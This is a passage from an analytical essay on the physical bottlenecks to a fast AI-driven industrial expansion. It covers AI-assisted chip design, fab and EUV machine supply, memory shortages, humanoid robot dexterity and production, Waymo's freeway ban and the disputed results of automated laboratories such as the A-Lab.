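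The critics therefore have the better case on the public tests. Google's best evidence is that its own chip designers kept using AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU, then 15 and 25 in the next two. Those designers had no reason to accept poor layouts, but outsiders can't compare the layouts with what annealing would have produced.

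Whether Google or its critics are right about AlphaChip makes little difference to how fast a takeoff could go. If Google is right, AlphaChip removes weeks or months from a design process that takes about two years. It removes less if the critics are right that computers could already do this step well.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google system that writes and tests programs, has improved the chips themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the system had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices, which is most of what an AI chip does. The change passed verification and went into an upcoming TPU. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google's designers were using the system regularly, and it had taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that used to take people months. A better circuit makes each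 chip more useful but doesn't get it made any sooner.

### The results of 2026

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the strongest evidence that AI can shorten a whole design. It went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI (2026) believes is the fastest anyone has developed an advanced chip of this kind. The company partly credits its own models. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that AI explored possible designs, shortened rounds of measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Two of the chip's main computing units came out 8% and 10% smaller.

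It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast. They think AI helped, but also mention a strong team, sensible compromises and a lot of money. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the normal time for a custom chip at one and a half to two years and notes that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next.

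AI also helped write programs for the chips once they came back. A new chip is of little use without fast programs. OpenAI's engineers and its coding agent, Codex, got three open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, running well on the chips within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI's programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

Many companies now sell AI for chip design. Synopsys, one of the three main makers of design software, is building a specialised model with OpenAI that will operate its tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). Synopsys also plans to release Autopilot, a platform of seven design agents, to all customers by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). TSMC has previewed an AI design kit,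 which Shilov (2026, *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*) describes as a way to speed up development as manufacturing processes get more complex. AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have left Google to found Ricursive Intelligence, which investors valued at $4 billion within two months of its launch (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI*).

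Some claims are much bolder than nine months. The startup Cognichip talks of cutting design time from months to days (Tom's Hardware, *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). Another startup, Architect Labs, had AI agents design a processor called Frostbite from scratch. According to Downing (2026), *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt in simulation as a simple conventional processor core, or 3.83 times on the programs that AI had not tuned for it. That is impressive for a design nobody has manufactured yet, although a simple core is easy to outperform.

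*Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that Synopsys also claims its verification agent reaches tested chip code up to 50 times faster. If verification is 70% of the work and becomes 50 times as fast, while the other 30% takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.30 + 0.70/50, or about 31% of the original. A two-year design would then take about seven and a half months. To reduce the time much further, AI would have to speed up the rest of the work too.

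Part of the gain will also go into harder designs. Wong and colleagues report that chips get about 50% more complex each year while designers get only about 20% more productive, so each chip needs about 25% more effort than one designed a year earlier. At that rate, if AI doubled designers' productivity once, the effort needed per chip would return to its earlier level in about three years.

### How much sooner the next chip would arrive

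Suppose an ordinary AI chip takes 24 months to design and then follows Jalapeño's schedule of 13 months from tape-out to first use and 25 months from tape-out to most of the output. The table shows what happens as AI shortens the design time while the factories stay the same.

| Design time | Start of design to first use | Start of design to most of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 37 months | 49 months |
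| 12 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| 9 months (Jalapeño) | 22 months | 34 months |
| None | 13 months | 25 months |

Halving the design time brings the chip into use a year earlier and shortens the whole process by about a quarter. Halving Jalapeño's nine months would save only another four and a half months. Even if AI designed chips instantly, most would still take more than two years to come into use.

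Companies don't wait for one chip before starting the next, though. OpenAI already has a second generation well into development and a third at an earlier stage. With enough design teams, a company could release a chip every year, or every six months, however long each one takes. The full lag matters when each generation has to run the AI that designs the next. In that case, if every generation doubles the available compute, halving the design time cuts the doubling time from 49 months to 37.

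Better design work can also save manufacturing time, because every serious mistake that verification catches before tape-out avoids another fabrication run. An AI that made the first version good enough to sell could save several months, perhaps as much time as it saves by designing faster.

AI could also save money. Sequoia Capital puts the cost of designing a chip on a 3-nanometre process, one of the newest, at $600–650 million, with 50 to 70% of it going on labour. If AI made that labour free, it would save $300–455 million per design, but that is at most a few hundred dollars per chip for a design that sells in the millions. Across the industry, design labour costs more than $80 billion a year, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of companies in the field. The larger effect may be that many more companies could afford chips of their own, all of which would need space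 in the same fabs.

A new manufacturing process takes longer to develop than a new chip. Intel gave early customers a preliminary design kit for its 18A process in September 2022 and the final version in July 2024, and the first processors went on sale in January 2026. Simulation helps because engineers can try out transistors on a computer before spending tens of millions of dollars on test wafers. AlphaEvolve has made one company's lithography simulations several times as fast, but the test wafers still have to go through the fab.

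### Building more fabs

Better designs get more out of each wafer, but making more wafers requires building more fabs. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, broke ground on a leading-edge fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and began volume production there in the spring of 2020, a little over two years later. Its fab in Nanjing, China, which makes an older generation of chips, began production less than two years after construction started in July 2016. In Arizona, construction started in April 2021 and production in late 2024, about three and a half years later.

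Physical limits don't explain why TSMC took so much longer to build a fab in Arizona than in Nanjing. TSMC blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its equipment, and it was also working with unfamiliar contractors and regulators. AI could plausibly help with all of this by planning the work and guiding less experienced people through it. Even if every fab were built as fast as the one in Nanjing, a new one would still take more than a year and a half.

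A long construction time needn't limit growth if companies start early enough. Suppose chip output has to double every year and a fab takes two years to build. The industry must always have three times as much capacity under construction as it has running. If a fab takes three and a half years, it needs about ten times as much. Since a leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, companies would have to be extremely confident about demand years ahead.

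### One supplier of lithography machines

An empty fab also needs equipment. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers that produce the light.

ASML sold about 50 EUV machines a year between 2023 and 2025, and about 300 in total from 2018 to 2025. At 50 a year, the world's stock would take six years to double. To double it in one year, ASML would have to make about 300 machines, six times its current output, and doubling it again the following year would take about 600. ASML tripled its yearly sales between 2018 and 2023. At that rate, growing sixfold would take about eight years.

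There are some ways around this. Each new model of EUV machine prints more wafers an hour than the last. Fabs can switch existing machines from phone chips to AI chips. Chinese manufacturers have made fairly advanced chips without EUV by printing each layer in several passes on older machines, though this is slower and wastes more chips. These methods could double AI chip output once or twice while ASML expands.

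### Packaging and memory

Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory, shows how quickly a shortage can ease. In late 2024 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company had more than doubled its packaging capacity that year, expected to do about the same in 2025, and still could not meet demand. Packaging equipment doesn't have to be as precise as chipmaking equipment, and TSMC could convert existing buildings, including a display factory it bought from the Taiwanese company Innolux.

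Memory supply has responded much more slowly. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and they make it on the same kind of wafers as the memory in phones and computers. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory. As AI companies bought more high-bandwidth memory, other buyers ran short of ordinary memory.

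By December 2026, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 than the year before, and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14% and to fall again in 2027.

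High prices have not produced enough new supply because new memory fabs take years to build. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in September 2022 and said in late 2025 that it expected the first wafers in 2027. Part of that delay came from memory makers' decision to cut investment when they lost billions of dollars in a 2023 slump, which left them with less under construction when demand returned. AI could improve their forecasts, but it can't make them willing to risk another glut.

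The shortage also shows that AI companies can keep growing for a while by outbidding other buyers, even when total supply doesn't grow. This can't go on for long, because if most of the committed half already goes to AI, taking all the rest would only double AI's supply once.

### Whether chips would hold back the whole economy

Binder calculated that an automated economy could double in about a year. A commenter suggested that leading-edge chip production would be the hardest thing to double, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky, but still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of physical capital to be the constraint, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by producing more in advance. He added that he hadn't investigated the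 question in detail, and that a chip shortage might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables.

The commenter wasn't persuaded that extra spending would be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought chips might become the constraint after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first.

Binder's figures support his claim about how many chips would be needed. The eight-chip server in his calculation costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers, which works out to only about $3,300 per worker. At that rate, replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about ten million chips. Nvidia alone already sells several million AI chips a year.

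But that depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker, and Binder's middle estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If it is a hundred times too low, the country would need a billion chips, and the shortage would begin before the first doubling. Binder accepts that computing costs far above his estimate could slow growth sharply for a time.

An input can also be hard to expand even when it is a small share of capital. EUV machines are a tiny part of the world's equipment, and an economy growing this fast could afford ten times the current price for them, but it still couldn't get them next month. If chip production had to grow 16-fold over four doublings, and each machine printed no more than it does now, the world would need about 4,800 of them. ASML would take ninety years to make the extra 4,500 at its recent pace.

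The commenter is probably right that chips would be among the hardest things to expand at first, and the memory shortage suggests that companies won't build far enough ahead without a push. Binder's reply is stronger once the expansion is under way, because an industry that has learned to double its output of lithography machines can order fabs years in advance and easily afford them. Chips would then delay fast growth until that industry is built up, which would take most of a decade at ASML's past pace. After that, they would limit the rate of growth only if some part of the supply, such as Zeiss's mirrors, could not keep doubling with the rest.

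## Whether robots can be made good enough and numerous enough

Even with plenty of chips, AI can expand mines, factories and power plants without people only if it has machines to do the physical work. Today's robots may not be good enough, and once good ones exist, factories may not be able to build enough of them. The two problems are connected, because a robot with better hands needs more parts.

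### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks lack of touch is the main thing holding robots back. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he writes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

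Companies such as Figure and Tesla train their humanoid robots largely on videos of people at work, which contain no touch data. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already knew how to record those signals and keep the parts that matter. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profits from humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Brooks considered the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

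Brooks's own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, but the history of robot hands supports his view. Researchers have built hands with jointed fingers for decades, and none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most factory robots still use suction cups or a gripper with two parallel fingers.

Binder replies that simple grippers can do a lot if something intelligent controls them. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, two rigid, cable-operated fingers with no sense of touch. Binder adds that a robot doesn't need to hold a drill made for human fingers, because a factory can attach the drill directly to the robot's arm. Cotra agrees that control is probably the bigger gap, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars.

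The match experiment partly supports them. The woman did light the match, and a robot that takes four times as long can still be useful if it is cheap and works all night. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. A person with a split hook can feel an object's weight through the arm. Both cases show that people can manage with much less touch than usual, but they don't show that a machine can learn to manage without any.

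### Wear and repair

Lee also worries that a robot with good hands could still break too often. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body works for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee thinks nobody will find a robot worth buying if a motor in its elbow grinds down every week and it has to go back to the factory.

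Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour. The robot would have to last at least that long to recover its price. One that wore out after a month would have earned only about $22,000, while one that lasted a year would have earned over $260,000 before repairs and electricity.

Durability also limits how many robots can be working at once. Factories that make ten million robots a year can keep at most 50 million in use if each lasts five years, but only about 830,000 if each lasts a month. If robots wear out as fast as they can build replacements, their number stops growing, so poor durability could slow this loop or stop it.

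The longest factory trials are short compared with a human career. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), a Figure humanoid spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours, about two-thirds of a full-time worker's hours. Agility Robotics' robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites, an average of roughly 870 hours each if the best estimate of 75 robots in service is right. These figures don't show how long the robots could have lasted, and companies rarely publish how often their robots need help or repair.

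Lee accepts that good hands and low cost can partly substitute for each other. If robots were very cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs and still get a lot of work out of the robots.

### What robots could do in 2026

The best results come from robots that repeat one task. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist reported that its model GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on tasks where its previous model had averaged 64%. GEN-1 folded boxes more than 200 times in a row without help, serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier systems.

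Each task took only about an hour of training data from the robot itself. Before that, the model had learned from half a million hours of people handling objects while they wore recording devices. This partly answers Brooks, because it shows that data from human activity can produce reliable manipulation, at least on some tasks. (Generalist says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.)

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time may still need supervision. If it folds a box every 12 seconds, it will fail about every 20 minutes. Unless it can recover by itself, somebody has to be nearby or watching remotely.

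Some companies already work this way. Physical Intelligence (2026), a startup that builds AI models for robots, described a robot that packed real customer orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with people taking over remotely when it got stuck. If that percentage is a share of working time, the robot needed about 17 minutes of human control in an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after at most about 28 such robots, and fewer in practice because several would sometimes need help at once. That would save a lot of labour, but it also fits Lee's prediction that people will keep doing the last few per cent of the work.

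Robots do worse in places they haven't seen before. In September 2026 Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The gain from that data is large, but Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had already identified folding towels as one of the tasks possible without touch.

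General-purpose language models have also become good at controlling robots by writing code. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above every specialised robot model in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index that combines many benchmarks. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

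The best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks with real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task took about half an hour and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues for a year, the model will finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it will finish about one in four. The faster forecast depends mostly on two models that came out within eight days of each other, so it is too early to rely on it.

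These results support Cotra and Binder's view of how much robots can still gain from better control. Success rates on the same tasks rose quickly because the software improved. But better control isn't always enough. Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 folded T-shirts on an industrial robot with an 80% success rate, although nobody had collected folding data for that robot. According to The Decoder, the company says this matched experienced human operators' first attempts with the same robot. If a person controlling the robot does no better than the AI, a smarter AI may need practice, better sensors or a better body to improve much further.

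### How many robots the world makes

Even if a capable robot existed, factories would still have to build it in large numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how fast they could do so. The table shows the study's figures for 2025 and output's doubling time, based on the trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
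|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling for humanoids, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The Chinese company Unitree sold the most humanoids in 2025, more than 5,500, but only about 9% of them (roughly 500) went to industrial uses. Quadrupeds are a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

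Demand for robots would rise sharply if they could replace manual workers. To estimate the effect on production, Denain and Rivière looked at how output of other complicated goods changed when a war suddenly increased demand. The table gives each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's.

| Product | Before the shock | After the shock | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
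| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the most relevant range. For robots, that range gives a doubling time of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. For humanoids, they suppose that current growth slows somewhat and that a shock arrives at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 a year. Under these assumptions, output reaches 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

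The top of that range looks too high. Going from 200,000 to 30 million in three years means multiplying output by 5.3 every year, which is faster than any of the wartime cases. Reaching 10 million means multiplying it by 3.7 every year, and American tank and rubber production grew faster than that. But governments in those wars wanted a limited number of tanks, whereas demand for a cheap replacement for human labour might be almost unlimited.

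### Factories and gears

A new robot factory takes much less time to build than a chip fab. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is no object, though ten to twelve is more usual. A new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, so the West could avoid much of the wait at first.

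They estimate the factory space needed from Agility's plant in Oregon, which aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. Allowing for some exaggeration, they assume it could make 6,000. Ten million humanoids a year would then need about 110 million square feet, or roughly twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. This workforce is small for such a large output, but it excludes the people who make the parts.

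Most parts wouldn't be a problem either. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The part most likely to run short is the reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

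The limit comes from dividing the world's yearly output of each kind of reducer by the number in one robot:

3 million planetary gearboxes ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

| Kind of reducer | Made each year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for heavily loaded joints such as thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
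| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

That is about 30 times as many humanoids as the world made in 2025, so reducers aren't limiting production yet. The calculation is generous in counting every reducer in the world, including those that other machines need now. If reducers became plentiful, the next limits would be torque sensors and precise position sensors, at 1.25 million humanoids a year, and then a type of screw that moves limbs, at 1.5 million.

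The disagreement about hands also affects how many robots can be built. Denain and Rivière counted the parts in a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors and their gears) in each hand, and if the industry copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. If that applied to every kind of reducer, the ceiling would fall to about 170,000 robots a year. So if Brooks is right that robots need hands much more like ours, they will be harder to mass-produce as well as to design. The world can build many more robots from the same parts if Binder is right about simple grippers.

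The supply of reducers should be easier to expand than the supply of lithography machines. Making reducers requires micrometre rather than nanometre precision and doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese companies are already investing heavily to compete with the Japanese firms that dominate the market. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand rose sharply.

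### Possible output by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the factory and parts estimates to forecast the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, assuming that demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
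| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Humanoid output is lower than in the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

Suppose production reaches ten million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate robots could. Ignoring robots that wear out, the world would have about 100 million by the end of 2033 and a billion early in 2037. Lee expects the path from a first working prototype to that many cost-effective robots to take 10 to 20 years. The difference between these two timelines is smaller than the difference between Lee's and Cotra's forecasts for AI that can sustain itself, so much of Lee and Cotra's disagreement must be about when a good enough robot will exist and whether it can work unsupervised.

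In Binder's more optimistic model of the transition, robot production would rise to tens of millions a year within a few years if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today. That model divides the economy into only 71 sectors, so it can't show a shortage of one kind of gear. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage and staff the whole expansion. They leave out superhuman AI that could plan it better and, for the most part, robots that help build more robots.

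Robots already make parts for other robots, on a tiny scale. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a two-armed robot called Axol smoothing the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly, after its makers spent four days improving the model that controls it. Denain and Rivière expect this kind of help to matter only after the first few waves of production. Their figures suggest this is because the robot factories need so few workers that free labour alone would not speed them up much. Robots would make a bigger difference if they could build factories faster or expand the supply of reducers.

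### Company targets and actual deliveries

Chinese manufacturers have delivered the most humanoids. AgiBot had built 10,000 in total by March 2026, and Unitree about 11,000 by mid-2026. The table compares the plans of four other companies with what Interesting Engineering found they had built or delivered.

| Company | Planned capacity per year | Built or delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (US) | 1 million on its first line | none confirmed from the new line by July 2026 |
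| UBTECH (China) | 5,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 | about 1,000 of its main model by December 2025 |
| 1X (US and Norway) | about 10,000 | no verified figure |
| Agility (US) | 10,000 | roughly 75 in service |

Tesla's plans are by far the largest. Early in 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. In July 2026 he said Optimus was harder to scale up than any other product Tesla had made, because everything in it was new and it had no existing supply chain.

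By October Tesla had started early production of its Optimus robot at its factory in Fremont, California. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expected it to take at least another year to reach the planned 20,000 robots a week. He expected to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to improve the AI, the hands and the robot's reliability, so that it doesn't wear out after a month of use. Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and collect training data.

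Musk's list includes points from both sides of the argument about minds and bodies. Fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but survive constant wear, and, as he pointed out, robots can't heal. Tesla has not said how many robots the line has made. Its quarterly report left the space for Optimus capacity blank (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Each robot has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest part limits output. If Optimus used as many planetary gearboxes as the robot in Epoch's calculation, building a million robots a year would take twice the world's current gearbox supply.

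### Waymo and the wait after a technology works

Robots may spread slowly even when they work and factories can build them. Lee's simplest example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver meals along pavements at four miles an hour. The robots need no hands, and they already worked well when Lee saw them six years before his conversation with Cotra. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects repair costs and thin profits.

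Waymo, the driverless taxi company, shows the delay more clearly. It opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but took almost four years, until August 2024, to reach 100,000 paid rides a week. Weekly rides then roughly doubled each year, reaching more than half a million by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). They are still a small share of all taxi rides.

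On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three drove into a closed construction area near Burlingame and another tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). The department called the cars an imminent hazard. It had already restricted them after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's fixes had not solved the problem (Technopolis News, 2026, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city but kept its cars running on ordinary streets.

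The order followed a few alarming failures, even though, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Because the cars share software, a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, and the whole fleet can lose access to freeways at once. Robots that share one AI model would have the same weakness.

Factories could avoid some of this. A robot behind a fence endangers fewer strangers than a car on a freeway, and its owner can often put it to work without a special permit. But an industrial explosion would also need robots on building sites, where the layout changes daily and people may be working nearby. Waymo's cars had trouble in places like that even after years of practice at a single task.

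## Whether automated laboratories can remove the wait for experiments

Robots could copy today's machines without much new science, as they do in Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling. Much faster growth would require new materials and processes, such as a tougher steel for gears or a new step in chipmaking, which engineers would have to test. They can rarely predict from theory exactly what trillions of atoms will do together, and a trace of impurity or a few degrees of heat can spoil the result. The effects of drugs are even harder to predict. A chemical that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient, or may do harm.

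### Where the time goes

The delay in an experiment has five parts. Researchers choose what to try, prepare the samples, wait for the process under study to finish, and read the result. If the result looks good, they repeat the experiment at a larger scale.

| Part of the delay | What can shorten it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | AI that reads the literature and learns from each result | Missing or misleading data |
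| Preparing samples | Robots that work day and night | Deliveries, breakdowns, jobs robots can't do |
| Waiting for nature | Hotter or harsher tests, in some cases | Cell growth, ageing, patient follow-up |
| Reading the result | Automatic instruments and analysis | Ambiguous measurements |
| Repeating at larger scale | Better models of the process | Building and running bigger equipment |

A laboratory with enough furnaces can test a thousand alloys in the time it takes to test one. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and it doesn't shorten a test that takes ten years.

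Cells grow at very different speeds. An *E. coli* bacterium that divides every 20 minutes has a billion descendants after 30 rounds of division, or ten hours. Human cells that divide once a day take a month to produce as many.

Engineers can sometimes speed up ageing with heat. As a rule of thumb, a chemical reaction doubles in speed with every extra 10 °C. A part kept 40 °C hotter than usual would then age 16 times as fast, and a ten-year test would take seven and a half months. This method fails if the heat causes damage that would never happen in normal use, or if the part wears out for a reason unrelated to heat.

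Suppose that thinking takes 60% of a project and experiments take the other 40%, one after another. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast, and the project still needs a fraction f of its experiments, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.6/s + 0.4 × f)

If thinking were infinitely fast but the experiments stayed the same, the speedup would be 1/0.4, or 2.5-fold. Halving the number of experiments as well would make it fivefold. Thinking just ten times as fast gives a 2.2-fold speedup, so almost all further gains have to come from running fewer experiments, running more at once, or making each one quicker. A tenfold speedup would require cutting the time spent on experiments by at least three-quarters.

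### The A-Lab and its missing discoveries

The best-known attempt to automate the whole cycle is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The process starts with a compound that calculations predict to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposes up to five ways to make it. Robot arms mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace for four hours, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged, so other software can work out from the pattern what the sample contains. If less than half of the sample is the target compound, the lab tries another recipe.

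In November 2023, the A-Lab team reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, trying about 21 recipes a day.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the result. He and his colleagues re-examined the 41 compounds and two more that the original team had made with human help. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that none of the 43 was new. The calculations had given every element its own places in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same places at random. About two-thirds of the supposed discoveries were probably known materials of this mixed kind. The automatic X-ray analysis had also accepted poor matches, and Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that it worked at "completely novice human level".

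Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave's first criticisms with more data. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to find out what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and dropped one compound that had been in the software's training data. Of the remaining 57 targets, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. They count a compound as a success even if some of its elements are mixed.

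The critics were right about the discoveries. The work is still useful, because robots made most of the compounds on a list without anyone telling them how. But the A-Lab sped up preparing samples much more than identifying them, and it took about two years to settle what the laboratory had made in 17 days. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of robot-run science (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recommends counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. The A-Lab would score very well on attempts and poorly on confirmed new materials.

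The A-Lab also ran fewer experiments by recording which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed, then skipping any recipe that would only lead to a mixture it had already recorded. Szymanski and colleagues say this can rule out up to 80% of possible recipes. In the 60/40 example, a project that dropped 80% of its experiments and did all its thinking instantly would go 12.5 times as fast. That is the best case, and it depends on many recipes passing through the same intermediate steps.

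The delay from the chemical reactions themselves was harder to reduce. Eleven of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make involved reactions that were too slow. People reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more compounds.

### Six months of protein recipes

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, keep the contents (called lysate), and add DNA and other ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", and that autonomous laboratories can remove that bottleneck.

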